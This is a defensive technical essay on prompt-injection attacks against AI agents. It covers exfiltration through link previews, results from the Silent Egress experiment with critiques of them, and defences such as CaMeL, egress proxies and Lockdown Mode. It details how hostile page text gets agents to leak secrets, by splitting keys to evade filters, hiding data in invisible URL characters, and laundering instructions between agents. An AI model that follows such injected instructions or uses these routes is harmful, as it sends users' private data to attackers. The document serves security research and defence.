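
A made-up ferry company might put these lines at the top of its timetable page:

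```html
<title>Timetable | Harbour Ferries</title>
<meta property="og:title" content="Winter timetable">
<meta property="og:description" content="Sailings from 1 November to 31 March">
<meta property="og:image" content="https://ferries.example/boat.jpg">
```

The card then shows a boat, the heading "Winter timetable" and the dates. People who open the page itself never see the "og" lines, which don't have to match the page.

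Previews can bring hostile text to an agent, and they can also carry private data away from it.

| | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the link | Usually a person in the chat | The agent |
| Who requests the page | The agent's own program | The messaging app |
| What moves | The page's title and description, into the context window | Data in the URL, to the page's server |
| What the attacker needs | Control over the text of a preview | An agent with private data that follows an injected instruction |

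A single attack can use link previews as both the way in and the way out. One preview brings in an instruction, the agent follows it by writing a link in its reply, and the preview of that link sends the data to the attacker. The agent doesn't need a fetch tool for this.

### Preview text that nobody asked for

A user might paste a link and write "Sam sent me this recipe, remind me to thank him". The user hasn't asked the agent to read the recipe, but some assistants fetch every link in a message and add the page's title and description to the context window.

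*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack by this route implicit prompt injection, a kind of indirect prompt injection in which the text arrives through automatic behaviour that the user neither requests nor sees. The attacker doesn't have to own the website. The paper mentions compromised advertising networks and text written by a site's users as other ways to plant the text, and many forums copy the title of a user's post into the preview tags.

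Such instructions seem uncommon so far, since Khodayari and colleagues found few in page titles and metadata, but a targeted attacker needs only one.

### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay built an assistant around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The context window held a short description of the tool format, a secret such as an API key, and up to 500 characters from each part of a web page. The user always asked the assistant to summarise the page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine technical step, to send the secret to the attacker's server, which recorded every request it received.

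The researchers put the instruction in four places: the title, the description, the body text and the text of a link. The assistant reached the page either directly or through up to three redirects. The instruction told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The attacker's server received a request in 423 of them (88.1%).

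| Place of the instruction | Secret sent whole | Secret sent in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 60 | 52 |
| Description | 58 | 39 |
| Body text | 60 | 48 |
| Link text | 60 | 46 |

*Runs with a request to the attacker's server, out of 60, calculated from the published rates.*

Redirects made little difference. Attacks succeeded in 213 of 240 runs with a redirect and 210 with direct delivery. A typical preview contains only the title and description, but those few hundred characters are enough for an attack. Instructions placed there succeeded in 209 of 240 runs, almost as often as those in the body and link text (214).

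In about 402 of the 423 successful attacks (95%), the assistant's answer was harmless and the data left only through the network request, so a safety test that examines only answers would have missed them.

The assistant never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. This confirms that the injected instruction caused the requests, though the result was expected because the server's address appeared only in the injected text. The 88.1% figure slightly overstates data theft because it counts any request to the server. When the instruction was to send the secret whole, 238 of 240 runs produced a request, but only about 232 included sensitive data in the first request.

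The figures for secrets sent in pieces have a more serious problem. Lan and colleagues define Leak@1 as the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request, and Leak@3 as the share with sensitive data anywhere in the first three. Any run that counts towards Leak@1 also counts towards Leak@3, so Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1. Yet they report a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%.

Even the 26.3% is hard to explain. By the paper's definition, any fragment of the secret counts as a leak, and about 77% of these runs reached the server, so the first request must often have carried no fragment, or the program that counted fragments missed many of them. The paper's claim that splitting the secret cuts Leak@1 by 73% is therefore unreliable. A filter that looks for a complete key can still miss one that arrives four characters at a time.

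The experiment also doesn't test implicit injection as defined, because the user asked for the page. The injection was unrequested only in the sense that people rarely see a page's metadata. A model setting a reminder to thank Sam might pay less attention to the recipe's description than one summarising the page.

Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple instructions. But they also favoured the attacker by placing the secret in the context window and giving the model almost no standing instructions, so the rate for a real product could well be lower. They suspect that more capable models, which follow instructions better and use tools more reliably, would be more vulnerable. However, they tested only one small model, and small models were the most likely to obey in Khodayari and colleagues' trials.

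### Warnings in the prompt and rules outside it

To compare defences, Lan and colleagues ran one of the 16 combinations 30 times with each defence. This combination used an instruction in the body text to send the whole secret, with no redirect.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt (the standing instructions) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
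| Tags and stricter system prompt | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious URLs | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" and "token" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Even with the stricter prompt, which prohibited following instructions from web content, the model followed them in 20 of 30 runs. Adding the tags reduced this to 17, but the difference could be due to chance. The tags alone made no difference. Similar labels helped somewhat in Pandey and Bhujang's tests with gpt-4o-mini, so this result may not hold for other models.

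The allowlist stopped every leak even though the model tried to send the secret in every run. But the test was easy, because the list contained three addresses of a fictional company and example.com, while the attacker used evil-collector.net. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could use an open redirect or a compromised site on the list.

The filter for suspicious URLs probably got a perfect score because the attack URLs contained a word it blocks. The filter blocks numerical addresses, a few domain endings such as .xyz, and paths that contain words such as "steal", "leak" or "collect". The first two rules would not catch the attack domain, which is not a numerical address and ends in .net, but the researchers' example attack URLs contain "/collect". An attacker could get past this filter by renaming the path.

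The next two rows are puzzling because the filters also affected how often the model tried. The filters run outside the model and check a request only after the model has written it, so they shouldn't change the first attempt. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when monitored, but they don't explain how it would detect the monitoring. The last of these filters had no attempts to block, so its 0% is not evidence that it works.

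A calculation suggests that it might not. The filter measures entropy, which is higher the more varied the characters in a text are, and blocks values of more than ten characters if their entropy exceeds 4 bits per character. The researchers' example of a secret is SECRET_API_KEY_12345. Of its 20 characters, 14 occur once and two occur three times each, so its entropy is

14 × (1/20) × log₂(20) + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3) ≈ 3.85 bits.

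The filter would let this key through whole. It wouldn't examine a four-character piece at all.

### When the messaging app sends the data

The assistant in Silent Egress sent the secret with its own web tool. An agent without such a tool can still leak data if its answers appear in an app that previews links.

Rehberger described this in 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published on Embrace The Red. According to the Slack documentation he quotes, Slack unfurls links by default in messages from apps as well as from people. He posted a link to his own website through a webhook, an address at which Slack accepts messages from programs. His server then logged a visit from "Slackbot-LinkExpanding".

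An injected instruction can get a chatbot to write a link to the attacker's domain with part of the conversation added to the URL. When Slack requests the link's preview, it sends that data to the attacker without a click. Embrace The Red adds that an attacker can encode the data in invisible Unicode characters, so the link looks ordinary to the user. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024), a note on Rehberger's post, points out that Discord unfurls links too. Willison had already written a great deal about prompt injection but hadn't thought of this route before.

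The allowlist that stopped every leak in Silent Egress would not stop this one, because the agent's machine contacts only Slack, which the company has to permit, and Slack's network sends the request to the attacker. The company's network records would show an ordinary chat message. OpenAI's check on URLs that its agents request would not stop the leak either, because it can't check a request that another company's app makes. OpenAI is aware of the risk, and @IT's *なぜChatGPTは「URLベースのデータ漏えい攻撃対策」を導入したのか* (2026), a Japanese report on that check, mentions link previews among the background requests that can leak data.

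One widely available tool had this flaw. When Anthropic introduced MCP, one of the example servers it published let agents post messages to Slack. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how an agent that processes untrusted data through this server could write links containing sensitive data, which Slack's preview programs would request. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists all default installations as affected. Anthropic no longer maintains the server, so Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* advises users, and directories that host a copy, to assess the risk and patch the server themselves if necessary.

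Images in email can leak data in a similar way, although the user has to open the message. Willison (2026) wrote about Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send emails to the user's inbox without approval. These emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email sent requests to those sites. An attacker could use this to obtain links that downloaded the user's OneDrive files without a login.

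### PromptArmor's public test

In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor set up a website where people could test their own combinations of agent and messaging app. It reported the results in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. If an agent wrote a link to the site and the app previewed it, the site recorded the request and any data in the URL. Visitors could then "claim" the record and name the agent that had produced it, or report combinations that had not produced a preview.

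The clearest example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often use through the messaging app Telegram. By default, Telegram previewed the links OpenClaw wrote, so an injected instruction could have leaked data without a click. According to Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, other risky combinations included Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's program for building agents) and Slack with certain bots.

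A recorded request is good evidence that an app fetched the link. The agent's name is less reliable, because visitors supplied it and nobody checked it. Visitors also chose what to test, so the most frequently reported combinations may simply be the most popular. A report that no preview appeared could reflect one user's settings. The test measured only whether an app fetched a link, not how easily an attacker could get the agent to write one.

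OpenClaw users can turn off Telegram previews by setting "linkPreview" to false in the configuration file, but this setting didn't always work. When Telegram rejects a formatted message, OpenClaw resends it as plain text. OpenClaw's *grammY Integration (Telegram Bot API)* (2026) records a fix from 25 January, shortly before the report, that made these retries respect the setting. In earlier versions, a user who had turned previews off may still have got one after a retry.

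OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.3.2, which followed the report, still listed previews as on by default. PromptArmor later added a note that the public test had ended, but the note doesn't mention any fixes by the messaging apps' makers.

### Who can turn previews off

In Slack, the developer of an agent can turn off previews by adding two settings to each message the agent's program sends:

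```json
{
  "text": "The report is ready: https://example.com/report",
  "unfurl_links": false,
  "unfurl_media": false
}
```

The first setting covers links to ordinary pages, and the second covers links to media such as images and videos. The program has to add these settings itself, because an injected instruction could cause the model to leave them out.

| Who | What they can do | What remains |
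|---|---|---|
| Maker of the messaging app | Offer preview settings for each message, bot or channel, and turn previews off by default for messages from agents | Developers may turn previews back on |
| Developer of the agent | Turn off previews for everything the agent posts, and keep preview text out of its context window | A person may copy the link into another message, which the app then previews |
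| Workspace administrator | Decide which agents may join and what they can read, and test them first | The administrator usually can't change the messages that another company's agent sends |

Apostol presents the fix as largely the messaging platforms' responsibility. PromptArmor itself divides the work more evenly, asking app makers to give developers control over previews and agent developers to use those controls or pass the choice on to users. It also suggests settings for individual chats or channels, so a company could keep previews in most channels and turn them off where an agent takes part. This would help administrators most, since they wouldn't have to rely on every developer to add the right settings.

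An administrator can repeat PromptArmor's test with any web server the company owns. The agent posts a link to that server with a new, made-up path, and the administrator checks the server's log for a request before anyone clicks the link. Testing direct messages, channels and edited messages separately is useful because OpenClaw's fallback bug affected only some messages. Hiding preview cards on one user's screen is not enough if the app's server still requests the page.

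An agent loses little if preview text stays out of its context window. When the user wants to know what a page contains, the agent can call its fetch tool, which applies the usual checks. In the recipe example, the agent can set the reminder without reading the preview or the page.

### What users lose without previews

Previews help people decide whether to open a link and notice when it leads to the wrong page. If an agent posts ten news articles to a channel every morning, turning previews off leaves ten bare URLs. The agent can write the titles itself, or its program can build a card from the page it has already fetched. The program then has to upload a copy of any picture, because a link to the original would cause a new request when the card appears. The text on such a card still comes from an untrusted page, so people shouldn't treat it as the agent's description.

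Slack's preview settings apply to each message separately, so a developer can also leave some previews on. For example, the program could allow previews only when every link in the message exactly matches one the user supplied. Previews are least useful for these links, because the user already knows them. Allowing links from search results as well would be more useful, but an attacker with many indexed pages could then learn something from which ones the agent posts.

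Turning off the preview doesn't remove the data from the link. If the agent writes "Open the report" and hides the URL behind those words, the user may click and send the data anyway. The program can reduce this risk by showing the full URL of any link that fails the check, with invisible characters made visible, or by removing the link.

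## Limiting what an agent can do after reading the web

Checking URLs, stripping hidden text and turning off link previews each block one route of attack, but none of them guarantees that a model will ignore instructions on a hostile page. Some designers therefore assume that a page will eventually mislead the agent and limit what a misled agent can do.

### Why designers plan for failure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injected instructions and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. Attacks tailored to each defence, developed through methods including automated search and a contest for more than 500 people, succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. One defence marked the border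 between trusted and untrusted text, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. These two let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the tailored ones.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and less determined ones can fail completely. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts to get secrets by email out of an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody succeeded. Willison still advises against systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

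In March 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should treat prompt injection like social engineering. Its example is an email about a company restructuring, apparently the one from ShadowLeak. The email claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system, and it worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI says filters usually miss such texts because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

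OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits the refunds. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what limits a person in the agent's position should have, and apply the same limits to the agent. An agent may need tighter limits than a person, because an attacker can use the same text against every company that runs the agent.

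### A supplier's hostile page

Suppose a buyer named Ines asks an agent with access to her mailbox to find out whether Tarn Fasteners, a made-up company, can deliver 5,000 steel brackets by March, and to email the answer to her colleague Jonas. Tarn's product page contains a paragraph for AI assistants, which claims that the sales desk needs the buyer's current quotes from other suppliers before it can confirm a date, and gives an email address to send them to.

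A single agent that can fetch pages, search the mailbox and send email has all the tools it needs to comply. It finds the quotes, sends them to Tarn and emails Jonas a correct answer about delivery. Ines sees a finished task and has no reason to check the sent mail.

### A separate model to read the page

One way to prevent this is to give web pages to a reader model that has no access to the mailbox and can't send email. Willison proposed an early version called the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model controls the tools and a quarantined model processes untrusted text. The protection depends on what the reader may return. For Ines's question, a developer could allow only these fields:

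| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Delivery by 1 March | Yes, no or not stated |
| Minimum order | A whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Price per bracket | Up to €1,000, in whole cents |
| Source | One of the five pages fetched |

Ordinary code rejects any other value. A hijacked reader can therefore choose among

3 × 1,000,000 × 100,000 × 5 = 1.5 trillion answers,

which is about 40 bits, or as much information as eight random letters. It can report a false price, but it has no field in which to write an instruction to search the mailbox.

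*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for figures in tables. A model writes a small program that takes a company's revenue only from the correct table cell, ignores all paragraphs and accepts only digits, commas and full stops. This is a position paper, so the proposal's success rate is unknown. Either version makes open questions harder to answer, because a question like "What do Tarn's customers complain about?" needs an answer in sentences.

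If the reader returns sentences, they can contain an instruction from the page. The reader may copy Tarn's request into its summary as a fact about the ordering process: "To confirm the date, Tarn needs the buyer's current quotes." The mail agent, which can search the mailbox, receives this from a source it trusts, without the suspicious page around it. The attack can therefore succeed even if the reader has no tools.

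Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents running on GPT-5.2. One queried a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one could send Slack messages and emails. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents carried out their tasks normally. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

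### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the Dual LLM pattern by fixing the agent's actions in advance. It works as follows.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the result of each tool call in a variable. The planning model never sees these results.
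3. When the program has to make sense of a text, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy.

For Ines's request, the program might look like this:

```python
page = fetch("https://tarn.example/brackets")
answer = reader("Can Tarn deliver 5,000 brackets by March?", page)
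send_email(to="jonas@buyer.example", body=answer)
```

Whoever writes Tarn's page can change the answer that Jonas receives, but can't add a line that searches the mailbox. The policy check in the fourth step is for programs that must take a risky value from a page. If Ines had asked the agent to send her specifications to Tarn's sales contact, the page would have supplied the address. A policy could then have blocked private data from going to anyone without permission to read it.

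*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, while agents completed about as many tasks as they did without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the same tasks among several cooperating agents and tried 949 attacks on each model and setup. They also tested an extension, multi-CaMeL, which sends requests and data between agents separately. Its interpreter refuses any request that contains text from a tool result, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

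| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded.*

With CaMeL in each agent, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, all by boundary laundering. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so these results are weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform against a skilled attacker. A better argument for the design is that even persuasive text can't add a step to a program that already exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any security policies, so the results measure the protection from the fixed plan but not from data tracking.

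CaMeL also lowered the agents' success rate on a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the restrictions to reduce success rates less for more capable models, and their results mostly support this.

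Fixed plans work worst when the agent has to discover what to do next. If Tarn had moved its delivery times to a new page, for example, the three-line program couldn't have looked for it. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks for *AgentDyn* that all require one, averaging 7.1 steps. Each task also depends on a helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer has to log in first. CaMeL and two other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

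*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan has branches, and the agent follows one according to what it finds. An attacker still can't add a branch, but can use a fake button to make the agent take the wrong one, which the paper calls branch steering. Xiang and colleagues would let the agent change its plan during the task. A second model would approve each change, but it would see only a structured description of it and none of the text from the web.

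Security policies also have gaps. CaMeL's policy for bank transfers on AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user. Xiang and colleagues point out that this blocks a legitimate request to pay an emailed invoice. But if a user asks the agent to pay a friend back for flowers, and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile page can inflate the amount without violating the policy.

### Taking tools away after the first web page

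Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires less change to an existing agent. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have only two of three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it: (A) it processes untrusted input, such as web pages; (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data; (C) it can change state or communicate externally. The rule resembles Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, which do damage without leaking anything.

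An agent can change its pair of properties during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the web without private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The surrounding program has to enforce this, with a rule such as:

```
after any web result:     untrusted = true
after any mailbox result: private = true
before a fetch, an email or any other outgoing action:
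    if untrusted and private: ask the user, or refuse
```

In Ines's case, the agent could read Tarn's page and then search her mailbox, but the program would stop it from emailing the quotes. The program would also block the email to Jonas until Ines approved it or the developer made an exception for colleagues. The program can reset the two values only when it starts a new session with an empty context window. If it copies a summary of the old session into the new one, it must copy the values too, because the summary may contain the instruction.

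Meta publishes no measurements of attacks or completed tasks under the rule. The case for it rests on the reasoning that an agent can't send out data it doesn't have, or send anything without an outgoing tool. The rule doesn't prevent wrong answers, and Meta acknowledges that it is poorly suited to background work, where nobody is available to approve an action.

### Controlling traffic outside the model

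Egress control works even when a hijacked agent can run any program. The agent runs in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, whose only network connection leads to a proxy. The proxy compares each request with rules that the agent can't change, including the address checks for internal machines. An allowlist of this kind stopped every leak in the Silent Egress experiment.

An allowlist of host names can still let data out through a permitted site, as it did in the attack on Claude Cowork. Willison recounts a similar attack on the email assistant Superhuman, which could load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same host and saves data from a simple page request, so an email with injected instructions got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. The proxy has to see the full URL to tell a form from a document. With HTTPS,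 this means decrypting the traffic, which exposes passwords and private data to the proxy.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that checks web requests and MCP calls at proxies. For each site it uses an approved map of the available operations, so it can allow one operation and block another on the same host. COBRA can't interpret free text in a permitted request, so an agent that is allowed to post comments on a site, for example, could post a secret in one.

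Rules about which commands an agent may run are less reliable than a sandbox. Snowflake's Cortex agent ran "cat", a command that displays files, without asking for approval. PromptArmor hid an instruction in a project's description that put a second command inside a "cat" command, and Cortex downloaded and ran the attacker's program. Willison prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to restrict the process.

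A sandbox can also leak through storage it shares with other systems. The makers of the coding tool Cline used an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and an instruction injected into a report's title could make the agent run code. The agent had no access to the keys for publishing new versions, but it shared a cache with the program that did, so an attacker could plant files there and steal the keys. Cline was slow to respond to a researcher's warning, and someone published an unauthorised version of the tool.

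The usual objection to allowlists is that they rule out open-ended research. Meta suggests letting a research agent browse the open web but keeping private data away from it. The agent in Meta's example uses a browser without saved logins and receives little personal information beyond the user's request.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies egress control to all of ChatGPT. It is optional and meant for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. In February it was available only on ChatGPT Enterprise and similar plans, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that OpenAI extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

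| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Limits it to stored pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | May block them, including images from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Turns them off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Prevents users from giving it network access |
| Files from the web | Blocks downloads for data analysis, but still allows uploads |
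| Connected apps, personal accounts | Blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections |
| Connected apps, managed company accounts | Leaves the choice to administrators |
| Memory and shared conversations | Leaves them unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Leaves its network access unchanged |

OpenAI advises administrators not to enable apps they don't trust, or actions whose results an attacker might be able to see. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk, but it can still bring private data into the conversation. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient, but an attacker could try to persuade them to do it.

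Willison approves of the mode because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. For Ines, the mode would prevent the leak, but the stored copy of Tarn's page might contain last month's delivery times.

### Asking the user

User confirmation makes the program pause before a risky action until a person approves it. This adds little protection if people approve nearly everything, as they did in Anthropic's comparison with Auto Mode. Each of the 1,053 paid testers in that study saw only one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and most approved it.

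Designers respond by asking for confirmation less often and showing more detail in each request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that a request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Ines would probably approve "Allow the agent to use email?" without thinking, but she is more likely to stop at "Send three suppliers' quotes to sales@tarn.example?" The testers in Anthropic's study were answering a series of requests, so their refusal rate may not apply to a rare and specific question, but it doesn't justify relying on confirmation alone.

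Some decisions need a person, however good the model is. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a software subscription is about to expire. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to do that. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking as many questions as possible at the start of a task. At that point, Ines could specify that only Jonas should receive an email, and the program could enforce this without interrupting her again.

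### Adaptive attacks and realistic tasks

Tests with fixed attacks and predictable tasks make defences look both safer and more useful than they are. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that is told only whether each attempt succeeded. It uses a model to infer the kind of defence from earlier attempts and write a new attack. They tested ten defences. A filter called PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Five of the defences stopped almost all the fixed attacks on this agent, but only one of those five, Progent, also withstood the adapted ones.

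Progent restricts which tools the agent can use, based on the user's request, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. But Li and colleagues found that agents with Progent completed far fewer tasks when they had more tools, because it is hard to write accurate rules for many tools. Xiang and colleagues warn that Progent lets a model update the rules after reading unfiltered text from outside, which an attacker could exploit.

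A stricter prompt takes much less work and is still useful. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, adding instructions to the prompt lowered the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models also became worse at their tasks. With filters designed for chat, the rate was about 44%. Even with the added instructions, about one attack in seven succeeded, so a stricter prompt doesn't justify giving the agent more access.

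The user's wording also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when users left the choice of action to the text, as in "do what the supplier's page says". Ines's question about a delivery date is safer because it leaves the page's author less room to suggest a next step. But many users delegate work to an agent because they don't know the steps, so developers can't expect every request to be specific.

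### The same page in a split system

The table below compares Ines's single agent with a split system. In the split system, a reader can fetch any public page but has no access to email, and a mail agent can use the mailbox but can't fetch pages. The reader returns only the four fields from the earlier table, and ordinary code passes them on.

| Step | One agent with every tool | Reader and mail agent |
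|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | The agent gets the whole task | The reader gets only the question about brackets |
| Tarn's page arrives | It enters a context window with access to the mailbox | It enters the reader's context window |
| The model follows the instruction | It searches the mailbox and finds the quotes | The reader has no mailbox to search |
| Data leaves | It emails the quotes to Tarn | The reader can send Tarn only what it already has, which is the question |
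| The answer arrives | Jonas gets the delivery date | The mail agent gets four values and emails them to Jonas |
| Remaining harm | A competitor has the company's prices | The values may be false |

If the developer replaces the four fields with a free-text summary, Tarn's instruction can reach the mail agent, and the last steps look like those of the single agent. The developer can avoid this by treating the summary as an attachment. The mail agent then receives only a reference to the text, and the program inserts the text into the email to Jonas after the mail agent has finished, so Jonas can read what customers complain about without the mail agent reading it. However, if Jonas has an agent that reads his mail, the summary is untrusted text for that agent too.

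The split protects the mailbox from web pages but not from incoming email. Anyone can email Ines, so the mail agent already has untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out. Meta suggests letting such an agent either read mail only from trusted senders, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Limiting recipients is more practical for a buyer, who has to read mail from strangers.

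Ines also loses some useful research. The mail agent can compare Tarn's price with her existing quotes, since it has both. But the reader can't search specifically for suppliers cheaper than her current one, because it doesn't have the price she pays now. If the program gives the reader that price, a hostile page can get the reader to put it in a URL. The reader can instead collect prices from twenty suppliers and leave the comparison to the mail agent. This takes more requests but keeps Ines's price private.

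### Controls for different kinds of work

Xiang and colleagues accept that an agent that can change its plan won't be perfectly secure. They aim to make attacks harder while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees toward less supervised tools. It recommends starting with a narrow purpose and expanding the agent's access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. How much access an agent can safely have depends on the work it does.

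| Work | Suitable controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public research | Open web access in a temporary browser, with no logins, private files or memory | False answers, and a question that reveals the user's plans |
| Coding | A sandbox with access only to the project and approved package sources, no production passwords, and human review before changes take effect | Harmful code in a proposed change |
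| Private data | A separate reader with fixed fields, or stored pages only, plus a list of recipients and confirmation for anyone else | False values, out-of-date information and slower work |

Coding is the hardest of the three to restrict, because the agent often has to follow outside instructions. The coding agent in Meta's example reads only material from known authors, which suits a company's internal code but rules out most public documentation. A separate reader helps with simple questions, such as the latest version number of a library, but it can't reduce an installation guide to a few fields. A fixed plan can't account in advance for what the guide will require.

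OpenAI's approach is to limit the harm an agent can do if it follows malicious instructions. In its example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may try, but the company's rules block the package and protect the test. The agent can propose a change but can't merge it into the main code. It may still waste time or propose a harmful change that the reviewer has to notice.
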